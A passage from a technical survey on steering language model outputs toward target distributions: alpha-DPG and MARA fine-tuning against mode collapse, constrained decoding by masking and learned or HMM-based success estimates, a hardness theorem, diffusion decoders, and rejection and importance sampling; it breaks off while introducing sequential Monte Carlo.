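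D_α(π, p) = (1 − s^α) / (α(1 − α)) + s^α · D_α(π_s, p).

The first term measures mistakes and the second measures imbalance among correct texts. As α approaches 1, only the first term grows without limit, so minimising the divergence becomes equivalent to maximising accuracy.

In training, each sampled text gets the weight (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1, which is −1 for an incorrect text. Suppose the model's probability has reached 95% for proof A but is still 0.1% for proof B. With α = 0, the weights are 0.04 for A and 10 for B, so the update strongly favours B. With α = 0.999, both weights are almost zero, so the difference between them is negligible compared with the −1 for an incorrect text, and the two proofs are treated practically equally, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Large ratios make training unstable at low α, so the method caps the weights at 10.

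### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. Variety is useful here because a hard theorem may require an unusual proof, and a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. The reference model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, has seven billion parameters. They trained it on about 10,000 solvable problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each.

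Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one success in 256 attempts. The main comparison method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. ReMax, RLOO and GPG are related methods. All four ran without a KL penalty except where marked in the table.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
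|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Training that rewards pass@k directly | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
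| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy by 15 points but solved 11 fewer problems than the reference model when both had 256 attempts. The reference model overtook it at about 16 attempts. On one problem examined closely, GRPO wrote the same proof all 16 times. The entropy of the lemmas used in proofs fell from 4.14 nats to 2.60 under GRPO, but only to 3.87 with α = 0.25.

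The strongest result is that changing α moves the model fairly predictably along the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. The evidence that α-DPG achieves the best coverage is weaker. Each problem is worth half a point, so α-DPG with α = 0.25 solved only two more problems than direct training on pass@k and three more than GRPO with a KL penalty. The evidence also comes from one model and one task, a limitation that Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge.

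None of these models came close to the ideal conditioned distribution, which would succeed on every attempt at every problem that the reference model can solve at all. Even with β = 0.1, the optimum of the penalised objective exceeds 99% accuracy on any problem where the reference model succeeds at least 1% of the time, yet GRPO with that penalty reached 60.7%. Training evidently stopped far from the optimum, so the results depend on the training process as well as the objective. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest separating these two effects by raising α gradually during training, but leave this for future work.

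### When the target itself is concentrated

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also treat the divergence as a key to the problem. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss to the target instead. They argue that under common settings the optimum puts most of its probability on one region of good texts, so even perfect training would give outputs concentrated in that region.

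An earlier version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), derives this from the ratio of two texts' probabilities under the optimum. For texts x and y,

log(p_β(x)/p_β(y)) = log(a(x)/a(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β.

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio is the same as in the reference model. Proof A therefore remains 90 times as likely as proof B for every β, and conditioning preserves this ratio too. A model that matched the conditioned distribution perfectly would take 91 draws on average to produce proof B.

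If the rewards differ, a small β exaggerates the difference. With β = 0.001, two texts that are equally likely under the reference model but differ by 0.1 in reward end up with probabilities in a ratio of about 10⁴³ to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that the optimum gives every option a non-zero probability. The lower-reward text here also keeps a non-zero probability, but 10⁻⁴³ is too small to be of practical use.

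Penalising KL(a‖π) instead of KL(π‖a) does not help. A reciprocal factor replaces the exponential one, as in the earlier politeness example, but texts with equal rewards still keep their probability ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that training with this penalty does not, in general, minimise the forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuition that forward KL preserves variety does not apply.

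### Rescaling the rewards

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good texts become equally likely under the optimum. The developer sets a threshold for a good text. Among the good texts in a batch, the one with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every good text x then receives the reward

r(z) + β · (log a(z) − log a(x)),

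while the other texts keep their original rewards. The bonus for an unlikely text exactly offsets its low reference probability, because a(x) exp(r/β) now has the same value for every good text. In the running example, proof B gets a bonus of β ln 90, which is only 0.0045 when β = 0.001. This is enough to change the target from 90 to 1 into equal shares.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for either answer. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers at nearly equal rates. However, their theory does not fully account for the failures of ordinary training. When rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the theory cannot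 explain why a model would stop writing 2, let alone why it would settle on 2.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests and scored its answers to a separate set of creative questions with a different reward model. Average scores were 1.32 for GRPO, 1.28 for RLOO, and 1.45 and 1.60 for MARA with the two directions of the KL penalty. The number of distinct kinds of answer per question rose from about 3.9 with the standard methods to 4.1 and 4.6 with MARA. Standard errors were about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the counts, so only the better MARA variant stands out, and only modestly. MARA did not improve a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning. When models proposed molecules for drug discovery, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules, but their broader structural variety stayed about the same or fell.

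MARA has a drawback that these tests do not reveal. It gives every text above the reward threshold the same probability, even when the reference model gives fluent texts a higher probability than clumsy ones. If the reward only checked that a text mentions Paris, a string of gibberish containing "Paris" would be as likely as a well-written sentence, and the model would mostly produce gibberish because there are far more such strings. The reward must therefore check everything the developer cares about. A short training run is unlikely to produce a model that mostly writes gibberish, because the model learns only from texts it samples.

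### Where the two diagnoses meet

Both groups treat KL-penalised reinforcement learning as matching a target distribution and advise developers to choose that target openly. They use the same formula for the optimum and agree that equally rewarded answers keep the probability ratios they had in the reference model. But they define diversity differently. Kruszewski and colleagues consider a model diverse if it keeps the reference model's variety, so a 90 to 1 ratio is correct. GX-Chen and colleagues think all good answers should be likely, which makes the same ratio already a failure.

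The Lean results support the first diagnosis. Conditioning makes every correct proof more probable than it was under the reference model, so this target cannot explain why GRPO solved fewer problems than that model. The second diagnosis matters most where rewards vary continuously and β is small, as with reward models for chat, or where the reference model rarely produces some of the good answers.

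A developer with a verifier can tell which problem they have by comparing the trained model's correct answers with correct answers obtained by rejection sampling from the reference model. If the trained model's answers are less varied, training has reduced diversity. If the two sets are equally varied but neither is varied enough, the developer needs a different target distribution.

### Whether diversity is worth keeping

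Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text were the best, nobody should want a model that writes only that text. They note that even for tasks such as translation, where one good output seems enough, the single most likely output is often poor. Methods that draw on the whole distribution, such as taking the most common of several answers, can do better. This supports having a varied distribution, although a majority vote still produces a single answer.

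There is a good case for the opposite view. If one answer looks best given everything the model has learned, replacing it with a random draw makes the result worse on average. If a user wants ten different answers, the developer can reward each answer less the more it resembles the previous ones. Someone who already has proof A and wants another would then get proof B without the 91 draws. The amount of variety would depend on the user's purpose, not on how varied the reference model's training text was.

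This alternative works best when the model can see its earlier answers. It usually cannot see them across separate conversations, so meeting a requirement such as "half of the biographies are of women" still takes randomness. The Lean experiment is a partial comparison because training on pass@k rewards a set of attempts directly. This training came within two problems of the best coverage but barely improved accuracy on single attempts.

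Closeness to the reference model may be a goal in itself or only an aid to training. The KL penalty keeps the model generating varied texts during training, and slows its changes so that the reward model continues to score texts similar to its training data. If the penalty is needed only for these effects, other methods could replace it. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, already limits how much each update can change the probabilities, and with careful tuning it may make the penalty unnecessary.

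If a language model is valuable for its predictions, the tuned model should stay close to the original as a matter of principle. Feedback then serves to select the relevant part of what the model has learned, and conditioning does this without distorting the rest. This matters most where people cannot reliably judge whether an answer is true, because stronger optimisation would favour answers that only look true.

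The right choice therefore depends on what the model is for. If a model generates scenarios for next year's harvest, droughts should appear in proportion to their probability, and it is an error for the model to generate only the most probable scenario. But an agent that decides which command to run on a server has little reason to pick a worse one at random.

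## Choosing each token under a constraint on the whole text

Training moves a model towards the target by changing its parameters. Another approach leaves the reference model unchanged and adjusts its next-token probabilities during generation. When the goal is to condition on a criterion, an exact formula gives the right adjustment.

### The exact rule

Let h be the beginning of a text, and let c(h) be the probability that the finished text will meet the criterion if the reference model continues from h. This probability equals the acceptance rate Z before the first token and b(x) once the text x is finished.

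Under the conditioned distribution, the texts that begin with h have the total probability

Σ a(x) b(x) / Z = a(h) c(h) / Z,

where a(h) is the product of the next-token probabilities in h. Dividing this quantity for h followed by the token v by the same quantity for h alone gives

p(v | h) = a(v | h) · c(hv) / c(h).

The conditioned model multiplies the reference model's probability of each next token v by c(hv)/c(h), the chance of success after choosing v divided by the chance before. The resulting probabilities sum to 1 because c(h) is the average of c(hv), weighted by the reference model's next-token probabilities. When these probabilities are multiplied over a whole text, the intermediate chances cancel, which leaves a(x) b(x) / Z.

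In the biography model, where 7.4% of outputs are about women, suppose that 95% of the biographies that begin with "Anna" are about women. Conditioning on "is about a woman" then makes the opening "Anna" 0.95/0.074 = 12.8 times as probable. The multipliers along any accepted text have a product of 1/Z = 13.5, so very little adjustment remains after "Anna". By contrast, in an example from Kim and colleagues that excludes texts with the word "malaria", the conditioned model has to make an opening such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely, long before the forbidden word could appear.

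The same derivation works for an exponential tilt if c(h) is the average of exp(λ·φ(x)) over the continuations of h. The tilt to 50% women makes "Anna" 6.4 times as probable.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives the rule for texts that must follow a grammar. It explains that the sum over continuations in c(hv) has no shortcut because the probability of the last token depends on every earlier token through a neural network, so the sum can't be split into smaller ones. Estimating the sum by sampling is also too slow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 100 trial continuations per candidate would mean generating five million texts to choose one token.

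### Masking forbidden tokens

The usual shortcut is to check only whether a valid completion exists. At each step, a parser finds the tokens that would make the constraint impossible to meet. The decoder sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. Developers use this masking to get valid JSON (a common data format) or program code. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that it is standard in open-source tools and in commercial products such as OpenAI's programming interface.

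Masking replaces c(hv) with 1 whenever it is above zero. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each independently "a" with probability 0.9 and otherwise "b", and the two must match. Masking leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged, because a match is still possible after either choice, and then forces the second token to match the first.

| | aa | bb | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 81% | 1% | 18% |
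| Conditioning | 98.78% | 1.22% | 0% |
| Masking | 90% | 10% | 0% |

A match follows "a" 90% of the time and "b" only 10% of the time, so the exact rule multiplies the probability of "a" as the first token by 0.9/0.82 and that of "b" by 0.1/0.82. This gives 98.78% and 1.22%.

A general formula shows which texts masking favours. If k₁ … kₙ are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step of x, masking produces x with probability

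a(x) b(x) / (k₁ · … · kₙ),

while conditioning divides by Z for every text. Masking therefore makes a text too common when the reference model would probably have broken the constraint along the way. For "bb" the product is 0.1, so the text is 0.82/0.1 = 8.2 times as common as it should be.

### How large the distortion is

Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, for a binary string that ends in 1. Without constraints, its output ended in 1 about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. With masking, every output satisfied the grammar, but only 30% ended in 1. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the only valid string from there was 00000, which the model would almost never have written without the constraint.

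Kim and colleagues directly measured the distance from a target distribution, Gemma-2B's 30-token texts conditioned on containing "amazing". The word appears in 0.23% of the model's ordinary texts. A simple sampler generated text from the model as usual and forced the word in as the last token if it had not already appeared. The forward KL between the target distribution and this sampler was 6.06 nats. The unmodified model is −ln(0.0023) = 6.07 nats away, so by this measure forcing the word achieved practically nothing. Almost all the sampler's outputs are ordinary texts with "amazing" added at the end, and texts that use the word naturally are as rare as before. A model trained with the distributional policy gradient, with failing outputs filtered out, was 0.633 nats away.

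Masking can also fail to satisfy the constraint. Dang and colleagues point out that standard tools allow a token if a valid completion of any length exists, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches the token limit. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) tested masking with GPT-2 Large on 110 patterns for natural-language text, and only 20.5% of the outputs matched their pattern within 64 tokens. If the second word had to be "cat", for instance, the model might assign "cat" a low probability and keep adding letters to the first word. Dang and colleagues prevent this failure by allowing a token only if the text can still be validly completed within the remaining length. This guarantees valid output but doesn't account for how likely the model is to produce a valid completion after each token.

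### Learning the chances from earlier samples

Park and colleagues propose an algorithm, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), that starts with masking and improves as it draws more texts. It initially estimates c, the chance that the model will complete a prefix validly, as 1 for every prefix that allows a valid completion. After each text, it works backward through the prefixes and subtracts from their estimates the probability of the tokens that the parser ruled out. The estimates never fall below the true values of c, and they converge to them as the number of texts grows.

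The algorithm cannot correct its estimate for an overrated option until it has sampled that option. In the two-token example, drawing "bb" once lowers the estimate for "b" from 1 to 0.1, and the next text is then "aa" with probability 98.9%, which is almost exactly right. But nine times out of ten the first draw is "aa", which lowers only the estimate for "a". The probability of "aa" on the next draw then drops slightly, from 90% to 89%.

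Tests with Mistral-7B used 36 problems, with 2,000 samples for each, and compared average values under each sampler with those under the target. On 15 problems about string-processing programs, the summed squared error was 2.26 for masking and 1.24 for ASAp. On 15 problems about operations on binary numbers, it was 1.85 for masking and 0.80 for ASAp. Masking did slightly better on the six sentence-parsing problems, with an error of 0.11 against 0.16, but six problems are too few to be conclusive.

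Reducing distortion did not always produce more correct programs. On one problem where ASAp converged quickly, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where it converged slowly, 69 were correct, compared with 363 for masking, which happened to favour the most likely outcome there. Park and colleagues consider slow convergence the main limitation. On some problems the distance from the target had barely fallen after 2,000 samples, so ASAp is of little use there to someone who wants one answer.

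Later methods try to get closer to the conditional distribution with less computation. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) accept some distortion and report task performance comparable to that of undistorted methods with much less computation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) presents a method that repeatedly revises valid texts, and gives an example in which rejection sampling would be slow because only 2 of 500 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B fit the grammar.

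Another option is to train the model to give allowed tokens more of the probability before masking. If they have nearly all of it at each step, the product k₁ · … · kₙ is close to 1 for every text and masking changes little. *GrammarRL* (2026) adapts models to a grammar with reinforcement learning. A frozen reference model computes the reward, which combines how likely the output is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this raised the scores of masked decoding by 9.8 points on average, with no extra computation during generation. However, the reward is based on output quality, so the trained model may not preserve the reference model's proportions among valid texts.

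### A theorem on what token-by-token models cannot do

All these methods approximate c. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no general method can always represent the conditioned distribution exactly as an efficient token-by-token model (Theorem 1). For some efficient language model a and efficient criterion b, no efficient token-by-token model has the same distribution as a conditioned on b. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. "Efficient" means that the time to compute the next-token probabilities, or to check the criterion, grows at most polynomially with the length of the text.

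The proof uses logic puzzles, which are lists of conditions on variables that can each be 0 or 1. For example, a puzzle might require that "x₁ is 1, or x₂ is 0, or x₃ is 1" and that "x₁ is 0, or x₃ is 0". Setting (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (1, 1, 0) satisfies both conditions, while (0, 1, 0) violates the first. Checking proposed values is easy, but finding out whether any solution exists is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

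Let a be a model that can write any puzzle followed by any proposed values, and let b accept a text only if the values solve the puzzle. The conditioned distribution then contains exactly the solved puzzles. If an efficient token-by-token model had this distribution, we could feed it any puzzle and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the puzzle's tokens. The product would be positive if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so we could solve an NP-complete problem efficiently, which contradicts P ≠ NP.

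The argument depends only on whether a probability is zero, and the more precise version of the theorem is that no efficient model has even the same set of possible texts. Perfect masking is therefore infeasible for this criterion too, because it requires deciding whether a puzzle can still be completed validly, which is the same hard problem. Masking works for grammars because a parser can quickly check whether a partial text can still be completed validly.

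Models trained in the ordinary way give every token a positive probability at every step. Kim and colleagues note that fine-tuning alone can therefore never rule out a text completely. This argument is simpler than the theorem, but the theorem is stronger because it also covers models that set some probabilities to zero.

The hardness result covers only one specially constructed pair of model and criterion, so it does not show that everyday constraints, such as avoiding the word "bad", are hard. Kim and colleagues know of no efficient exact method for even such simple constraints with a neural model, and they doubt that one exists, but they offer no proof. They do list some cases with exact solutions. If the criterion fixes the beginning of the text, one can continue from that beginning. If the reference model predicts each word only from the previous few, one can combine it with a constraint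 on which words appear and compute every probability exactly.

The theorem also does not rule out close approximations, since a model counts as a failure even if it differs from the target only on texts with a total probability of one in a billion. It does not rule out samplers that discard drafts either. Rejection sampling draws exactly from the conditioned distribution, and is fast if the reference model solves most of the puzzles it writes. The theorem does not apply because the sampler never has to compute the probability of a puzzle before generating its solution. Kim and colleagues conclude that strict guarantees require some checking of finished texts during generation.

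### Predicting the chance with a trained model

A developer can train a second model to approximate c. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have an attribute, such as being formal. During generation, it multiplies the reference model's next-token probabilities by the classifier's predictions and rescales the results to sum to 1. The method needs only the reference model's output probabilities, not its parameters, and it can control several attributes at once by combining their classifiers. Yang and Klein report gains in completing poetry couplets, controlling the topic and making translations more formal.

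Each attribute needs its own classifier and labelled data. In principle, the classifier must score every next token at every step, so practical systems score only the most likely candidates. Because c depends on how the reference model would continue the text, a classifier trained on human writing estimates a somewhat different chance.

The rule depends on ratios of probabilities, so rare criteria are difficult to handle. For example, the word "Wikileaks" appears in 0.008% of GPT-2's texts. If an opening raises that probability to 0.08%, the opening should become ten times as probable. A classifier that predicts 0.1% for every opening always has a small absolute error but misses this tenfold difference.

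Small errors can also compound over a long text. Suppose that at every step of one text, the classifier's prediction is 1% higher than the average of its predictions one token later. After 200 tokens, the text is 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3 times too probable compared with a text where each prediction equals that average.

Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni provide indirect evidence that a classifier can be decent at judging samples but poor at steering a model. They trained three classifiers to steer a diffusion model, a different type of text generator, towards outputs that match a pattern. Given one valid and one invalid sample, the classifiers ranked the valid one higher 74% to 81% of the time. Yet none of the steered outputs matched the JSON patterns, and at most 2.3% matched the natural-language ones. Steering with the best classifier raised the average score it gave the outputs from 0.4 to 0.6 without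 making them valid. Exact formats are an especially hard case, harder than formality, because one wrong character makes a text invalid.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, work with rewards instead of yes-or-no attributes. They train a value function V(h), which predicts the average reward of the finished text if the reference model continues from h. They then choose the next token v with probability proportional to

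a(v | h) · exp(λ·V(hv)).

Controlled Decoding uses the exponential of the average reward over the continuations, whereas the exact rule for an exponential tilt uses the average of exp(λ·r). Controlled Decoding therefore undervalues a prefix that usually leads to mediocre texts but occasionally to an excellent one. Its rule is optimal for a different objective, which controls only the next token and leaves the rest of the text to the reference model.

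In the two-token example, suppose the reward is 1 for a match, so the values after "a" and "b" are 0.9 and 0.1. Setting λ = 2.75 gives the first token the right probability. At the second token, the exact rule forbids a mismatch, but this λ only makes one less likely, and 1.1% of the outputs fail. A larger λ reduces the failures but makes "a" too likely as the first token.

The method can also work in blocks, drawing several candidate continuations of, say, 30 tokens and keeping the one with the highest value. This requires far fewer evaluations than scoring every possible token. Mudgal and colleagues report that one value function can also steer a model it was not trained for. Other developers train value functions to predict safety.

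### Computing the chance in a simpler model

The related methods GeLaTo (2023) and Ctrl-G (2024) avoid training a predictor for each constraint. They train a hidden Markov model to approximate the language model, then use it to compute the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. A hidden Markov model moves between a limited number of hidden states. Each state has fixed probabilities for the next state and for the token it produces, so the model's future depends only on its current state.

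Ctrl-G expresses the constraint as a finite automaton, a machine that reads the text one token at a time and moves between a finite number of states of its own. For "contains the word amazing", two states can be enough, one for "not yet seen" and one for "seen". If z is the hidden state, s the automaton's state and r the number of tokens left, the chance of success is

c(z, s, r) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(v | z′) · c(z′, s′, r − 1),

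where the sum runs over the next hidden state z′ and the next token v, and s′ is the automaton's state after reading v. With no tokens left, c is 1 if the automaton accepts the text and 0 if it does not. Working backwards from there gives every chance exactly.

The language model still supplies the next-token probabilities, and the simpler model supplies only the chance of success by which each is multiplied. Every output meets the constraint, because that chance is zero for any token that makes success impossible. Errors in the simpler model affect only the proportions among valid texts, and even a rough model helps. If the simpler model put the probability of "a" at 0.8 instead of 0.9 in the two-token example, the output would be "aa" 97.3% of the time, which is much closer to the correct 98.8% than the 90% from masking.

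Kim and colleagues explain that one hidden Markov model can serve many constraints without retraining, but its quality depends partly on how many hidden states it has. Adding hidden states requires more computation, because the method has to cover every combination of a hidden state and an automaton state. With 1,000 hidden states and a ten-state automaton, that is 10,000 combinations for each position. An automaton must also be able to check the constraint, which excludes criteria such as "is not toxic" or "is a correct proof". Kim and colleagues add that the original work judged its outputs mainly by task performance and did not focus on their distance from the conditioned distribution.

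Dang and colleagues published the newest version in 2026. They represent the automaton as matrices that graphics processors handle efficiently, and multiply it with a hidden Markov model to form one larger model. They tested the method on function calls, sentences with required keywords and database queries. A sampler that draws several texts in parallel and reweights them needed significantly fewer texts to approach the target with this method than with masking.

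### Diffusion language models

Some newer models, called masked diffusion language models, start with a row of blanks and fill in a few at a time, in any order rather than left to right. At each step, the model predicts every blank separately. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *DConstrain* that two tokens can each be valid on their own but clash when filled in together. If the model fills both positions of the two-token example at once, 18% of the outputs don't match.

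Predicting the blanks separately also makes them independent within a step, so an automaton can compute the exact probability that a full set of predictions is valid. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, use this to draw a complete valid text at each step. The decoder then keeps only the tokens scheduled for that step.

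*Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov et al., 2026) proves that this is still not conditioning in general, even though each step is exact. In its example, a three-token text must be any number of a's followed by at least one b. The last token is already "b", and the model fills in the middle one next. The model initially gives "a" and "b" equal probability in both blanks. If the middle token is "a", the first must also be "a", which seems to have a chance of 0.5. If the middle token is "b", any first token is valid. The decoder therefore chooses "a" for the middle with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3.

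Once "a" is in the middle, however, the model revises its prediction and makes "a" 90% likely as the first token. The true chance of success was therefore 0.9, not the 0.5 that the decoder computed from the earlier prediction, and conditioning would have chosen "a" with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 1) = 9/19, or 47%. The error disappears if the model fills in all the blanks in a single step or if there is no constraint. Otherwise, Thimmaiah and colleagues correct it by running several copies of the generation and weighting each by the ratio of the revised chance to the earlier one, here 0.9/0.5.

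Other constrained decoders can damage the text much more visibly. DINGO, an earlier method, selects the most probable valid text at each step instead of sampling one. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni applied it to the diffusion model LLaDA with their natural-language patterns. Nearly all the outputs were valid, but their perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, rose from 23.9 to 222.8. An AI judge rated their fluency at about 4 out of 100.

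The paper's own method, DIFFINITY, uses a continuous diffusion model, which gradually refines a set of numbers and turns them into text only at the end. At each step, it computes the probability that the current numbers would yield a valid text and shifts them to raise that probability. On the same patterns, 92.9% of the outputs were valid. Perplexity was 60.0, compared with 61.6 without constraints, but fluency fell from 46.0 to 35.8. On JSON patterns, only 68.4% of the outputs were valid. Generation took about two to three times as long as without constraints.

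An automaton can also be stricter than the developer intended. JSON allows the fields of an object in any order, but an automaton that tracks which of k required fields are present needs at least 2ᵏ states, or over a million for 20 fields. Earlier exact decoders therefore fixed the order, which excludes valid outputs that the model may consider more probable. Cao and colleagues store the list of completed fields in memory during generation instead of building it into the automaton. On a benchmark of function calls, this raised DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 37.27% with a fixed order to 81.56% with any order.

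## Sampling with rejection and reweighting

Training and constrained decoding produce samplers that only approximate the target distribution. Discarding some of their outputs, or weighting the outputs and choosing among them, can reduce the error. Some of these corrections are exact, while others approach the target only as computation increases.

### Rejection from a better proposal

Rejection sampling from the reference model is exact but takes 1/Z draws on average, where Z is the probability that a draw meets the criterion. GUARD, a method from Kim and colleagues, instead trains or prompts a second model to approximate the target distribution, samples from it until a text meets the criterion, and returns that text.

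Let q be the proposal, the model that supplies the drafts, and let Z_q be its acceptance rate. The returned texts have the distribution q′(x) = q(x) b(x) / Z_q. The target p contains only texts that pass, so the identity derived earlier for conditioning the reference model also holds for the proposal:

KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q′) − ln Z_q.

The forward KL between the target and the proposal, KL(p‖q), equals the error that remains after rejection, KL(p‖q′), plus a term that depends only on the acceptance rate. Neither term can be negative, so each is at most KL(p‖q). If KL(p‖q) is 0.5 nats, for example, at least 61% of drafts pass, and the returned texts are at most 0.5 nats from the target. The distributional policy gradient minimises the same forward KL, so training with it raises the lower bound on the acceptance rate and reduces the upper bound on the remaining error.

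The table applies the identity to the biography model with the criterion "is about a woman". It assumes that half of the reference model's biographies of women are about athletes.

| Proposal | KL(p‖q) | Removed by rejection | Left after rejection | Draws per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, 7.4% women | 2.60 | 2.60 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 50% women, half of them athletes | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 2 |
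| 50% women, 90% of them athletes | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 2 |
| Only women, 90% of them athletes | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 1 |

Rejection removes failing texts without changing the proposal's relative proportions among the texts that pass. The model that writes only about women starts closest to the target, but rejection cannot improve it because all its texts pass.

### A required word and a happy ending

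Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two criteria that the reference model rarely meets. The first experiment used the task from the previous section, in which Gemma-2B must generate a 30-token text containing "amazing". Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, cutting the average number of draws per accepted text from 435 to 2.4. If this is also the model that came within 0.633 nats of the target after rejection, its forward KL before rejection was 0.63 + 0.88 = 1.51 nats, a quarter of the reference model's.

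In the second experiment, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short everyday stories received a sad two-sentence opening and had to finish the story happily. A story passed if a classifier gave its last sentence a score above 0.98 for joy. The acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, which reduced the average number of draws per accepted story from 200 to 3.3.

The simplest way to train a proposal is to draw texts from the reference model, keep those that satisfy the constraint and fine-tune on them. In 800,000 draws, this yielded only about 1,840 texts containing "amazing", and the trained model soon stopped improving. The distributional policy gradient kept improving because more of its texts pass as the proposal gets better. It worked best after a warm start, in which the researchers prompted the model to use the word, drew 10,000 texts and fine-tuned on those that passed. For the "amazing" task,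 this combination gave a higher acceptance rate and a smaller error than any model fine-tuned on the reference model's passing texts.

Prompting also raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the accepted texts were far from the target and less varied. The table shows the similarity among accepted texts, so lower numbers mean more diversity.

| | Target | Trained proposal | Prompted proposal |
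|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing", overlap in two-word sequences | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| "Amazing", similarity in meaning | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Stories, overlap in two-word sequences | 0.744 | 0.753 | 0.827 |
| Stories, similarity in meaning | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

The prompted model tended to use "amazing" near the beginning, whereas the word appears fairly evenly throughout texts from the target distribution. Its stories also turned cheerful more abruptly. Rejection cannot correct either difference, because these texts already meet the criterion.

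GUARD guarantees that every text it returns meets the criterion, as long as it keeps sampling until one passes. A deployed system needs a limit on the number of attempts. With an acceptance rate of 30.6%, ten samples in a row fail 2.6% of the time, and the system must then return something else, such as a refusal.

The guarantee covers the criterion as the developer coded it, which may differ from what the developer wanted. One accepted story about a badly behaved boy called Mike ends with "This gift has made a huge difference to my son." The sentence is happy enough to pass the classifier, but the rest of the story mentions no gift and no narrator with a son.

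### Correcting the proportions

A more general form of rejection can also correct the proportions among passing texts. Let P(x) again be the target without its normalising constant. The sampler accepts a draft x with probability P(x) / (C · q(x)), where C is at least the highest ratio P(x)/q(x). It is then less likely to accept texts that the proposal produces too often, and the accepted texts follow p exactly.

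This rule also works for exponential tilts. To get 50% women from the biography model, one can accept every biography of a woman and 8% of the others, which takes an average of 6.8 draws per accepted biography.

With a trained proposal, the highest ratio is usually unknown and can be enormous. Quasi-rejection sampling therefore uses a smaller C and always accepts texts whose ratio exceeds it, so those texts remain too rare. Kim and colleagues tried this with a deliberately poor proposal that was about 2 nats from the target after ordinary rejection. Halving the divergence took 1.36 times as many draws as ordinary rejection, and reducing it to a tenth took almost ten times as many. They measured divergence only in the position of "amazing", so the full divergence may have been larger.

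Another option is importance resampling, which draws K texts from the proposal q, gives each the weight P(x)/q(x), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The distribution of the chosen text approaches the target as K grows.

Lipkin and colleagues give an example in which masking badly distorts the distribution. A model starts with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time, and the second token has to be "a". After a first "a", the model writes another "a" only 1% of the time, while after "b" it writes "a" 99% of the time. Masking produces "aa" 90% of the time, but under conditioning "aa" has a probability of only 8.3%. The importance weights are 0.01 for "aa" and 0.99 for "ba". With these weights, resampling from ten masked texts returns "aa" 39% of the time, and resampling from 100 returns it about 9% of the time. Ten texts are too few because 35% of such batches contain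 no "ba".

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance resampling weights only finished texts, so it spends computation on texts that were unlikely to succeed from an early point. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the weights during generation. It advances K partial texts together, which statisticians call particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each partial text by one token drawn from a proposal.
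2. Weight each partial text by how promising it now is.
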